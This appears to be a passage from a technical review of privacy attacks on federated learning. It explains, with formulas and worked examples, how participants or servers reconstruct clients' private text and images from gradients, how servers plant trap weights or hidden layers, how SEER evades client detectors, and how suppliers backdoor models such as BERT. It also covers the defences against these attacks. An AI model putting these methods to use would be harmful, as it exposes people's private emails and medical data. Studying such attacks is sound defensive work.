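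In a model with three dimensions, the embeddings of two tokens in a batch span a plane, and any token whose embedding lies outside that plane was not in the batch. But if the client adds a third token whose embedding lies outside the plane, the three embeddings span the whole space, and this test can no longer rule out any token in the vocabulary. The same thing happens in a real model when the batch contains about $d$ tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues call this limit "the wall".

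To put the tokens in order, the server repeats the test on the second attention layer. In GPT-style models, the vector at each position of that layer depends on the token there and all the tokens before it. The server can therefore take a beginning such as "the patient", add each recovered token in turn, and keep only the extensions whose vectors lie in the second layer's span. In a batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens, the first test narrowed GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible first tokens, and the second test narrowed those to the correct 32.

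The table shows the overlap between recovered and original words (the ROUGE-1 score) for film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2, $d$ = 768 | LLaMa-2 7B, $d$ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

A larger model therefore leaks more text. When the attacker is a participant, however, the batch includes the tokens of every other client in the round. Four clients with 16 sequences of 16 tokens each contribute 1,024 tokens, which is too many for a model with a hidden dimension of 768.

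### Removing sentences one at a time

Shrikanth and colleagues get past the limit by recovering a few sentences, subtracting their gradients and searching the remainder.

The attacker first lists the tokens the other participants used by finding which rows of the model's embedding table changed, as Melis and colleagues did. The hidden dimension doesn't limit this step because every token has its own row. In a test with 128 sequences, the attack found 866 of the 921 tokens, with no false positives.

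Next, the attacker builds candidate sentences from the list. It starts one search from each token, tries every listed token as the next word, and keeps the four best partial sentences at each step. To rank them, it uses the gradient of the output layer, which has a row of weights $W_k$ for each token $k$. The formula resembles the one for output biases in the keyboard attack, but it multiplies each term by the model's internal state $h_t$ at that position:

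$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = \sum_{t:\; y_t = k} h_t \;-\; \sum_t p_{t,k}\, h_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that came next, and $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the model gave token $k$. The first sum adds the states after which someone's text continued with $k$. Suppose the attacker has built "the patient has a broken", and a client's sentence begins that way. The attacker's copy of the model then reaches the same state as the client's copy. If the gradient row for "wrist" points in a similar direction to that state, "wrist" probably came next.

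The second sum is a background shared by all rows, and the attacker filters out most of it. The attacker also gives a small bonus to fluent text. In the 128-sequence test, the full attack recovered 100 sequences exactly, compared with 48 without the fluency bonus and none without the gradient signal.

Most candidates are still wrong, so the attacker checks each one by computing the gradient it would produce. If the sentence is in the data, its gradient should appear in the other participants' average gradient at the same scale for every token. For example, if the rows for "broken", "wrist" and "Tuesday" all equal 0.01 times the values that the candidate predicts, the attacker accepts the sentence. If the three factors are 0.01, 0.3 and −0.2, the attacker rejects it. A token that also occurs in other sentences usually fails this check because its row mixes several contributions. The attacker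 therefore requires only three tokens to agree, including one near the end so that it doesn't accept half a sentence. Sentences with unusual words, such as names, should be easier to confirm because those words are less likely to occur in other sentences.

Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences, each at its measured scale, and starts again with what remains. Tokens that a recovered sentence shared with other sentences now have cleaner rows, so more candidates pass the check. In the 128-sequence test, the attacker recovered 51 sequences in the first pass and another 49 in the next seven. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack removes recovered images from a batch in a similar way.

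### How much text the attack recovers

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the openly available models Pythia-160M (hidden dimension 768), Pythia-410M (1,024) and GPT-J-6B (4,096). The private data were film reviews (SST-2), emails from the energy company Enron, and medical papers from PubMed. The table gives exact recoveries for Pythia-160M with 16-token sequences.

| Other clients' data | Tokens relative to hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical papers |
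|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients, 32 sequences each | 2.7 times | 100 of 128 | 123 of 128 | 117 of 128 |
| 8 clients, 64 sequences each | 10.7 times | 42 of 512 | 48 of 512 | 76 of 512 |

The abstract reports exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, but doesn't name the model or dataset. Only one listed configuration reaches exactly four times, using GPT-J-6B and 16 other clients, each with 64 sequences of 16 tokens, for a total of 16,384 tokens. The 80.2% probably comes from this larger test, since the attack recovered 96% of the emails at 2.7 times the hidden dimension.

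The attack is limited by the number of different tokens rather than the total number. One of its calculations separates the contributions of different tokens in a wider internal layer of the model, which has no unique solution if there are more different tokens than that layer has dimensions. Repeated tokens cause problems well below that limit because each repetition mixes another context into the same row. If no candidate passes the check, the attacker has nothing to subtract and the process stops.

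From a single averaged update over 128 Enron sequences, the attack recovered a person's name with a street address, several phone numbers, a remark about a doctor's appointment and the opening of a confidentiality notice. The sequences are often only the first dozen or so words of an email. The attack can recover longer sequences when there are fewer of them. With four clients and eight emails each, it recovered every sequence when length was capped at 16 to 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96. It also began to accept false sentences as the cap rose. Only 80% of its results were correct at 64 tokens and 67% at 96, so the abstract's claim of 100% precision doesn't hold for longer text.

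The attack takes little compute. On one A100 graphics processor, it took about a minute or less for most tests with 32 sequences and 11 to 19 minutes with 64.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER and two other attacks recovered no exact sentences in any of their tests, even below the hidden-dimension limit. This makes those attacks look worse than they are. When a model trains to predict the next token, the last token of a sequence is only a target, never an input, so DAGER can't find it, and a sentence without its last token doesn't count as exact. One of the other two attacks was *SOMP* (2026), which looks for a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. Shrikanth and colleagues had no original code for SOMP, so they wrote their own version. Their own new attack also did better than the others in almost all settings on measures that give credit for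 partly correct text, which is stronger evidence of an advance.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs two consecutive versions of the model. A hospital that takes part in every round receives them automatically. A phone running Google's keyboard has to wait days before joining another round, so it would normally miss the next version.

Shrikanth and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the learning rate and the number of clients. It can manage with less, because the subtraction depends only on the ratio $\eta / c$:

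$$w_t - w_{t+1} = \frac{\eta}{c}\, g_{\text{own}} + \frac{\eta}{c} \sum_{j \neq \text{own}} g_j$$

An attacker could measure the ratio $\eta / c$ by putting a very rare token in its own data. If nobody else used the token, the change in the token's embedding row is $\eta / c$ times the attacker's own gradient for that row, so dividing the change by that gradient gives the ratio. Subtracting the attacker's contribution from the update then leaves a multiple of the others' gradient. The size of that multiple doesn't matter much, since the attack measures the scale of every sentence.

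The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, which is more restrictive. It reads gradients from the embedding table, the output layer and a layer in the model's first block. Many organisations instead train adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and leave the original weights unchanged. If the embedding table isn't trained, the attacker can't read the token list from its gradients.

Adapters don't protect text from a server. DAGER scored 94 to 95% on LLaMa-2 with LoRA, a common type of adapter. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same setting and lists a rogue employee of the server company as a possible attacker. Both attacks start from an individual client's gradient, which a participant doesn't have.

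The full attack also works only on "parallel-residual" models such as Pythia and GPT-J. Each block of a language model contains an attention layer and a second layer that processes each position separately. In most designs, the second layer receives the attention layer's output, which mixes in information from other tokens. In a parallel-residual model, both layers receive the block's original input. The second layer's values in the first block therefore depend only on the token at that position, so the attacker can compute them without knowing the rest of the sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues use this to separate the gradient by token.

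A reduced version of the attack works on other designs, but less well. On GPT-2 it accepted 57 candidates across all tests, 38 of them exact, and it found nothing with 512 sequences. GPT-2 also uses one table for both input and output, so every row changes, which hides the token list. Many small models meant for phones do the same. On Mistral-7B, which keeps the tables separate, the reduced attack recovered 7 of 32 film reviews.

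The derivation assumes that each client takes a single gradient step. Shrikanth and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates and found no change in recovery. The learning rates may have been so small that the model hardly moved during local training, which would keep the update close to a multiple of one gradient. Larger rates may well hurt the attack, since DAGER's score on GPT-2 after ten local passes fell from 99.8% at a learning rate of 0.00005 to 84.2% at 0.0005.

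### Secure aggregation, clipping and noise

Secure aggregation doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker needs only the combined model, which the server has to send out for training to continue. The attacker doesn't learn which client a sentence came from, unless there is only one other client or the text reveals its source, for example in an email signature.

*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes a related attack on secure aggregation in a federation without a central server, tested on short social media posts. The attack recovered one post, "Where are all the banana slugs?", word for word, and others as loose or incomplete paraphrases.

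Clipping made no difference to Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which still recovered 100 of the 128 sequences. Using the Adam optimiser on the server reduced recovery to zero. Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, so in the first round the update contains little more than the entries' signs, and the attack needs their sizes to compare scales. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that a method designed for Adam might still succeed.

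Adding random noise to the shared gradient also reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested. Central noise helps here because the server adds it before any client receives the new model.

But an attack that depends on exact matches can fail under noise even when much of the text is still recoverable. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TIGER* for a server that attacks one client's gradient. Their method replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a search that gradually moves unknown embeddings as close as possible to the gradient's span. With added noise, DAGER recovered almost nothing from a GPT-style model, while TIGER still scored more than 70% on word overlap at noise standard deviations of up to 0.001. TIGER needs one client's gradient, so it isn't a ready-made attack for a participant, but its results are a good reason not to treat Shrikanth and colleagues'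 zeros as proof of protection.

Noise harms the model most in small federations, where participants are most dangerous. Melis and colleagues tried participant-level differential privacy, and their model failed to learn. Their method needs thousands of participants to average out the noise.

### Clients that send harmful updates

Participants can recover each other's images as well as text. Wilson (2025), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, subtracted two consecutive models and searched for images that would produce the combined gradient, treating all the clients as one large client. With 16 images per client and three local steps, the attack produced recognisable images with up to eight clients, but only some were recognisable with 16 clients. The attacker's own images should be among the results, so the attacker can try different learning rates and image counts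 until those images are reconstructed correctly.

Wilson used image generators to clean up the results. One produces photorealistic pictures that match the recovered image only in general shape and appearance, so the finer details may be invented.

Wilson's client follows the protocol, but *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers one that deliberately sends harmful updates. Images become harder to recover as the model improves, so a client that slows down training can keep the other clients' data exposed for longer. The simplest way to slow training is to reverse the sign of every entry in the client's update, which pushes the model in the wrong direction.

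Yue and colleagues tested this with ten clients and small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Reversed updates lowered the digit model's accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1%, and the attacker reconstructed images with less error than a passive client did. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it proves an upper bound on the reconstruction error, and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls. An operator would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy, but might not suspect an attempt to extract data.

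The usual protection against harmful updates is robust aggregation, which discards updates that look unusual or reduces their influence. This can help a curious client because fewer updates remain in the average. In the extreme case, a rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the difference between two consecutive models comes from one client. Against a passive attacker, every robust method that Yue and colleagues tested made reconstruction easier than it was with no defence.

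During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise added by the clients led to better reconstructions because it slowed the training, but later on, strong noise made reconstruction harder. Some defences worked against particular attacks. For example, taking the median of the clients' updates was effective when the attacker reversed its own update and the training used clothing images. But an operator would have to know which attack to expect, and Yue and colleagues point out that the attacker can switch methods between rounds.

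## A server that alters the model to expose data

The server sets the weights of the model that the clients train, and a client's gradient depends on those weights as well as on its data. The server can therefore choose weights that make the data easy to recover from the gradient. The client then trains as usual and sends back a normal update.

The attacker must be able to change the model for at least one round. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch and colleagues consider attacks by the company that runs the training or by a rogue employee, and *ARES* adds anyone who briefly breaks into the server. An employee who can only read stored updates can't run these attacks.

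### Trap weights

A neuron that fires for only one record in the batch reveals that record. With ordinary weights, this happens only by chance. Trap weights, which Boenisch and colleagues described in 2021, make it happen much more often.

For each neuron, the server makes a random half of the weights negative. It gives the other half the same magnitudes, but positive and multiplied by a factor $s$ slightly below 1. Clients normally scale their inputs to between 0 and 1, so the negative half usually outweighs the positive half and the neuron stays off. It activates only for a record with unusually large values where the weights are positive.

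Take a neuron with weights (−1, −1, $s$, $s$) and a batch of three records:

| Record | Neuron's value, $s$ = 1 | Neuron's value, $s$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.13 |
| B = (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7) | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| C = (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4) | −0.7 | −0.91 |

With $s = 1$, the neuron fires for both A and B, so its gradient mixes them. Lowering $s$ to 0.7 makes it fire only for B. Other neurons have their negative weights in different places, so some of them will fire only for A or only for C.

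The attack's success depends heavily on the factor $s$. On ImageNet photos, it recovered 1% of a batch at $s$ = 0.97, 46% at 0.99 and 6% at 0.995. If $s$ is too low, hardly any neuron fires, and if it is too high, most neurons fire for several records. The table shows the share of records recovered exactly from batches of 100, using a layer of 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
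|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 26% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25.4% | 65.4% |

The abstract's figure of more than 50% for ImageNet requires a layer of 3,000 neurons. The passive peeling attack has since recovered more ImageNet photos from a layer of the same width, so these numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Unlike peeling, trap weights have also worked under FedAvg when the network is fully connected. From clients with five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack recovered 58% of the images after one local pass and 62% after five.

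Averaging over many batches makes the attack much less effective. On MNIST, recovery fell from 54% to 2% when the server saw only the average over 20 batches. The server therefore needs to see a client's update on its own, or to use fake clients that help isolate it.

### Sorting records into bins

Diana and colleagues' attack on tabular data refines an older design from *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), which adds a layer at the front of the network. The neurons in this layer all measure the same quantity, such as a photo's average brightness, and differ only in the cutoff above which they fire.

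A bin is the range between two neighbouring cutoffs, $l$ and $l+1$. If it holds only one record $x$, subtracting the two neurons' gradients and dividing recovers it:

$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W_l} L - \nabla_{W_{l+1}} L}{\partial L/\partial b_l - \partial L/\partial b_{l+1}}$$

This works only if a record contributes equally to every neuron it activates, so the server gives all the neurons the same weights in the next layer.

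Suppose a client has four images of two pixels each: A = (0.1, 0.2), B = (0.3, 0.7), C = (0.9, 0.4) and D = (0.6, 0.9). Their brightness values are 0.15, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.75. The images contribute 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 to the bias gradient of each neuron they activate. The server uses five bins.

| Bin | Neuron fires above | Fires for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | After subtracting the next row and dividing |
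|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D | (0.38, 0.55) | 1.1 | (0.05, 0.10) / 0.5 = (0.1, 0.2), which is A |
| 2 | 0.2 | B, C, D | (0.33, 0.45) | 0.6 | Nothing left: empty bin |
| 3 | 0.4 | B, C, D | (0.33, 0.45) | 0.6 | (0.06, 0.14) / 0.2 = (0.3, 0.7), which is B |
| 4 | 0.6 | C, D | (0.27, 0.31) | 0.4 | (0.675, 0.775), a mixture of C and D |
| 5 | 0.8 | None | (0, 0) | 0 | Nothing: empty bin |

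Using more bins makes records less likely to share one. With 64 records and 128 equally likely bins, a record has a bin to itself with probability $(127/128)^{63}$, or about 61%. Fowl and colleagues estimate a lower recovery rate, with 156 bins needed to recover half the batch, because they treat every possible set of bin totals as equally likely. In their test with 64 ImageNet photos and 128 bins, most of the reconstructions were practically identical to the originals.

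An attacker who wants just one record can use a single narrow bin. If the batch has $n$ records and each lands in the bin with probability $1/n$, the chance that exactly one does is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

This hardly depends on $n$, so a larger batch gives little protection. Fowl and colleagues recovered a photo of a minibus from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images, with a legible number plate that they blanked out for publication. For ResNet-18, this version adds only about 1% more parameters.

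The extra layer can also train as an ordinary layer for any length of time. Anyone with access to the server can later start the attack by sending out the malicious values.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, hiding the malicious layer in an adapter. Language models usually train with Adam, whose running averages mix information from successive steps, so they try to give each training text its own neuron, which changes at most once during local training. The adapter adds the same number to every entry of the model's internal state, and the normalisation step that follows subtracts it again, so the model works as well as before. Using BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, they recovered 59 to 79% of the training texts as text with similar meaning.

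### Making one record dominate the batch

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, leave the network's structure alone and change only its last layer. This layer has a row of weights $W_j$ for each class $j$. During training, each image sends the following signal back to the rest of the network:

$$\sum_j (p_j - y_j)\, W_j$$

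Here $p_j$ is the probability the model gives class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The server picks a target class $c$, say goldfish, and sets every other row to zero, which leaves only $(p_c - y_c)\, W_c$. It also gives the other classes a very large bias, so $p_c$ is close to 0 for any image. The factor $p_c - y_c$ is then about 0 − 0 for a photo of a dog, which contributes almost nothing, and about 0 − 1 for a photo of a goldfish, which contributes fully.

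A bias of 10 is enough to show the effect. With three classes and a score of 2 for goldfish, $p_c$ is 0.00017, so a goldfish photo counts about 6,000 times as much as a dog photo. Wen and colleagues used a bias of 1,000.

If the batch contains several goldfish, the server separates them by one internal feature $f$ of the network. It sets the goldfish score to $\beta(f - \theta)$, with a large $\beta$ and a cutoff $\theta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 100, $\theta$ is 1, and three goldfish photos have feature values of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. Their goldfish scores are −20, 10 and 50, while every other class scores 0. The model gives the last two photos a probability of nearly 1 of being goldfish, so their errors are close to zero. It gives the first a probability of nearly 0, so almost all of the batch's gradient comes from that photo. The attack also requires images of other classes to have feature values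 below the cutoff, which happens more often late in training.

To find a good cutoff, the server divides the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives the average feature value of the goldfish photos. In the next round it sets the cutoff at that average, which removes about half of the photos, and then it repeats the process. Wen and colleagues needed about eight rounds on average to isolate one image among 256. The server can run that many rounds with a hospital that takes part in every one. A phone may never return, so the server first estimates the feature's distribution from other phones and then makes a single attempt. In a test with batches of ten, this isolated exactly one image 39% of the time.

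The attack exposes images with extreme feature values first and takes much longer to expose those with values near the middle. Wen and colleagues warn that this could expose underrepresented groups more than others.

To reconstruct a photo from its isolated gradient, Wen and colleagues used Geiping and colleagues' search. For batches of 32, the reconstruction score (PSNR, where higher is better) rose only from 14.0 to 17.4. Results were better on a simplified vision transformer, for which another attack can calculate a single image directly from its gradient. The score there stayed at about 21 for batches of 2 to 256, while the same calculation without magnification saw its score fall to about 8.

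### What the server no longer has to know

An active server can do without most of the facts that a passive one often needs.

| Attack | What the server changes | What it has to know about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Passive search for matching images | Nothing | Often the labels and batch statistics |
| Trap weights | The first fully connected layer, and any convolutions before it | A suitable value of $s$ |
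| Bins | An added layer, or an existing early one | How one quantity, such as brightness, is distributed |
| Gradient magnification | The last layer | Nothing in advance; it measures a feature from updates |
| Diana and colleagues' attack on tables | Weights and biases | The range of each column |

The server can easily get the images it needs to tune $s$ by sending an ordinary random model in the first round and picking out the recognisable images that leak by accident. Boenisch and colleagues estimate that collecting 100 such images, which is enough to tune the attack, would take updates from 17 clients for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Similar public data also works. A value tuned on ImageNet was also the best one for Open Images, another photo collection, but a value tuned on CIFAR-10 recovered only 26% of house-number images, compared with 40% for the best value.

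### What a client could check

Altering the model also leaves evidence that the client could find. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a client could detect every earlier attack of this kind on image networks.

Trap weights and bins work only if the raw image reaches a fully connected layer. In a convolutional network, the server must either add such a layer at the front or turn the convolutions into filters that copy their input. Setting up these filters in ResNet-18 means rewriting about 98% of its weights. Each filter has a single non-zero entry, which never happens in normal training, so a client could find them with a short script.

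This argument doesn't cover tabular data, where the network may begin with a fully connected layer anyway. Trap weights with $s$ = 0.99 look much like ordinary random ones, but because the positive half is always slightly smaller, every row of the layer adds up to less than zero. A client that knew to check the row sums would notice this.

A client can detect gradient magnification by inspecting its gradients. Garov and colleagues proposed D-SNR, which divides the length of the longest single-record gradient in a layer by the sum of the others' lengths. If four records have gradients of length 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 9 / 1 = 9. In a more typical batch, with lengths of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8, it is 1.2 / 2.8 = 0.43. The client takes the highest ratio over all layers and skips the round if it is too high. Wen and colleagues' attack makes the ratio infinite. When Garov and colleagues weakened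 the attack enough to pass the check, it no longer worked. Overfitted models sometimes fail the check too, but they do expose a record.

The researchers then built an attack, SEER, to get past their own checks. In SEER, the server trains the shared model together with a decoder that only the server has. The first part of the decoder is a linear map, so applying it to a sum of gradients gives the same result as applying it to each gradient and adding the results. The server trains this map to send every image's gradient to roughly zero, except that of the image with a chosen property, such as being the brightest in the batch.

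Suppose three images have the gradients (2, 2), (4, 4) and (1, 3), and the secret map subtracts the second number from the first. The client sends the sum, (7, 9), which maps to −2. The first two gradients map to zero, so the −2 comes from the third image alone. The client sees nothing odd, because the third gradient isn't the longest. The second part of the decoder then turns the −2 back into an image.

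SEER recovers only one image per batch, but it does so reliably. Garov and colleagues got a good reconstruction from 88 to 99% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 batches of 64 to 512 images. In a comparison on batches of 128 images, SEER succeeded undetected 90% of the time. Gradient magnification succeeded up to 77% of the time, but undetected at most 8% of the time. "Undetected" here means only that SEER passed the checks its designers had in mind when they built it. SEER needs images to train on, but they don't have to resemble the client's closely. After training on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, it recovered an image from 98% of batches of skin-lesion photos. Training took up to a week on one graphics processor.

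In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) trace SEER's high success rate to batch normalisation, which lets the model single out the brightest image in each batch. Without it, the server has to fix a brightness level in advance, which again limits the success rate to about 37%. Many newer networks don't use batch normalisation. SEER also relies on the client taking a single training step, because further local training overwrites the weights that the server prepared. The single-step requirement is the stronger objection to SEER, since a server that recovered an image from every third batch would still be a serious problem.

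Wang and Li also found that D-SNR misses the bin layer, although anyone who looks at the weights can easily see that layer's repeated rows. Before the client sends anything, their own detector trains the received model for five steps on 128 local records and checks for abnormal jumps in selected layers. This took less than a second, but on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card rather than on a phone. The detection results in the paper's main text are for Wen and colleagues' attack, which D-SNR already catches.

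Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, object that this detector monitors a fixed list of layers. They tested four newer attacks, including SEER, and report that clients can detect them from improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the loss and gradients. Their method assumes that each client has kept its own model from the last round it joined, so a client in its first round has no earlier model to use for comparison.

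The evidence on the attacks published so far favors the defenders. But each detector appeared after the attacks it catches, and Garov and colleagues warn that attackers can easily adapt to checks designed for particular attacks.

### Whether real clients look

A check protects clients only if they run it. Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply the parameters they receive "without verification". Garov and colleagues tested their checks in research software, as did Wang and Li, and neither paper describes a deployed system that uses them.

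Standard software already gives clients some protection against added layers. Wang and Li point out that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard machine-learning libraries, raise an error or ignore the extra values if a server sends weights for a layer that the client's model doesn't have. *ARES* likewise assumes that clients would reject a changed architecture, because the parties normally agree on it in advance. Boenisch and colleagues instead assume that the server's operator chooses the architecture. Either assumption can hold, depending on the deployment. A hospital that has agreed on a network with its partners will notice an extra layer. A phone gets both the network and the software that loads it from the same company, so the two will match even if the company has added a layer.

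The same applies to every other check. Phone users can't realistically inspect a model themselves. Suliman and Leith needed full administrative access to a phone just to copy Google's model. The check would have to be part of the app, and an operator that wanted to attack its users could leave it out. It would still help against an employee or intruder who can change the model on the server but not the app. Fowl and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an outside organisation supplies a model to another party's training service but can't change the client software.

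### The supplier of the starting model

Federated training often begins with a model that somebody else has already trained. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes the typical sequence, in which a model trained on public data is adapted centrally and then trained further on the clients' private data. The supplier of the first model takes no part in the federated training but has set all of that model's weights.

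Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a supplier can use this to collect training records. The supplier never sees an update, only the finished model, so a captured record has to survive thousands of later training steps. Their solution is a neuron that works once, which they call a data trap. It fires for a rare record $\hat{x}$, and the training step that follows writes the record into the neuron's weights. The same step changes the neuron's value for any later record $x$ to

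$$(w \cdot x + b) - \eta\, g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. Suppose a later record would have given 0.2, $\eta g$ is 5 and $\hat{x} \cdot x$ is 0.6. The value is now 0.2 − 5 × 1.6 = −7.8, so the neuron stays off and its weights stop changing. The supplier compares them with the originals, and dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives the record.

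The trap shuts only if $g$ is large and positive. Feng and Tramèr connect the neuron to the output through very large weights, so that when it fires, the model confidently predicts an arbitrary class. If there are many classes, this prediction is almost always wrong (99.9% of the time with 1,000 classes), and a wrong prediction produces the $g$ they need.

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of records across different tasks from the widely used image model ViT and text model BERT. The recovered photos were grey and low-resolution but recognisable, and some sentences were almost perfect. The traps take up part of the model, which lowers its accuracy, and a trap that fails to shut can ruin the training. Feng and Tramèr report only runs in which that didn't happen. They also assume that the victim trains all the weights, not just an adapter.

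Their victim was a single organisation, not a federation. In a federation, averaging would shrink the change that shuts a trap, so a trap that one client had set off might open again for another. But a federation also makes the finished model easier to get, because every client receives it, and if it ships inside an app, so does everyone who installs the app.

A second paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes an attack that plants weights to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that suppliers publish checksums, short codes that reveal any change to a file. These would expose a tampered copy of a well-known model but not a dishonest original supplier. *TriShield* (2026), whose author works at the phone maker Honor, proposes a defence against a server that plants the backdoor in a language model.

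Traps in the weights also have trouble capturing random strings such as passwords, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), which instead puts the backdoor in the code that comes with the model. Supplying training code gives an attacker more freedom than supplying weights. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) uses a few malicious lines of code to train a second, hidden model inside the client's model that memorises the client's images. In *FedCVESA* (2026), the server adds a term to the loss on chosen clients, so that training gradually writes selected records into the parameters. Clients could catch either attack by reading the code before they run it.

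## Reconstructing data despite secure aggregation and distributed noise

Secure aggregation and distributed noise protect a client only if enough of the other clients in the round are genuine. The server usually decides who takes part, and clients cannot independently verify one another, so a dishonest operator can fill the rest of one real client's round with fake clients.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*. The same group had designed trap weights, which make many neurons fire for only one record in a batch. By combining trap weights with fake clients, they recovered images and text from a system that used both secure aggregation and distributed noise.

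### Filling the round with fake clients

The attack targets one client per round:

1. The server adds fake clients to the population in advance.
2. For a round with $M$ places, it selects the target and $M - 1$ fakes.
3. It sends out a model with trap weights.
4. The target trains on its data, clips its update, adds its share of the noise and masks the result. The fakes contribute zeros and add no noise.
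5. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum, which is the target's slightly noisy update.
6. The server divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to recover the records.

Suppose a round has four clients, the target and three fakes, and one entry of the target's gradient is 0.30. The target adds noise of 0.02 and the fakes contribute 0, so the server receives a sum of 0.32. The fakes could also send realistic gradients, as long as the server knows them and can subtract them afterwards.

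The attack doesn't break any cryptography, as Boenisch and colleagues stress. The masks cancel correctly and the sum is exact. But the protocol's guarantee requires a minimum number of honest clients, and this round has only one. The server needs to misbehave in only a few rounds, so the model can train normally in the others.

### How much noise remains

With distributed noise, each client adds Gaussian noise with variance

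$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}$$

Here $c$ is the clipping limit, $\sigma$ sets the total noise relative to that limit, and $M$ is the number of clients in the round. Because the divisor is $M - 1$, the intended variance of $\sigma^2 c^2$ is reached without any one client's noise, from the other $M - 1$ clients alone.

In the main experiments, $c = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$. The total noise is meant to have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the target's own share has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 (a variance of 0.01 / 99). If the other 99 clients are fake, that share is the only noise left. In a larger round the share is even smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.003 for 1,000 clients.

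Central noise gives even less protection against this attack, because a dishonest server can leave it out. Google's 2023 keyboard system used central noise, so a server that isolated one phone would have received that phone's clipped update without any noise.

A value of $\sigma = 0.1$ is very weak to begin with. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the exact relation between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is

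$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{c}{s}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, prove a more general version of this formula. The table applies it to one round of 100 clients with $c = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

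| $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ if all clients are honest | Target's own share of the noise | $\varepsilon$ if the other 99 are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 0.01 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 91 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1 | 4.4 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 92 provides no privacy guarantee in practice, so the main experiments don't show that fake clients defeat a strong guarantee. The real $\varepsilon$ values may be even higher, because the experiments appear to clip each layer separately, so a whole update could be longer than 1.

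Stronger noise would make the attack harder. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 clients, the target's share of the noise is 0.1, ten times as much as in the main experiments. But that share is the only noise the server sees, and it shrinks as the round grows. Boenisch and colleagues also recovered a few very clear images with $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten clients, where the share is 0.033. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 clients, the share is almost the same, 0.032, although $\varepsilon$ would be 4.4 if everyone were honest. The attack should therefore also work against a reasonable one-round guarantee if the round is large enough.

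### Averaging the noise away

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient can amplify even a small amount of noise. Suppose a neuron's bias gradient for a record is 0.05. Noise of 0.01 in the weight gradient then causes an error of 0.2 in a pixel whose value lies between 0 and 1. If the bias gradient is only 0.005, the same noise causes an error of 2, which hides the picture. The bias gradient is also noisy, which adds to the error. Because bias gradients differ between records, some records came out much more clearly than others under the same noise.

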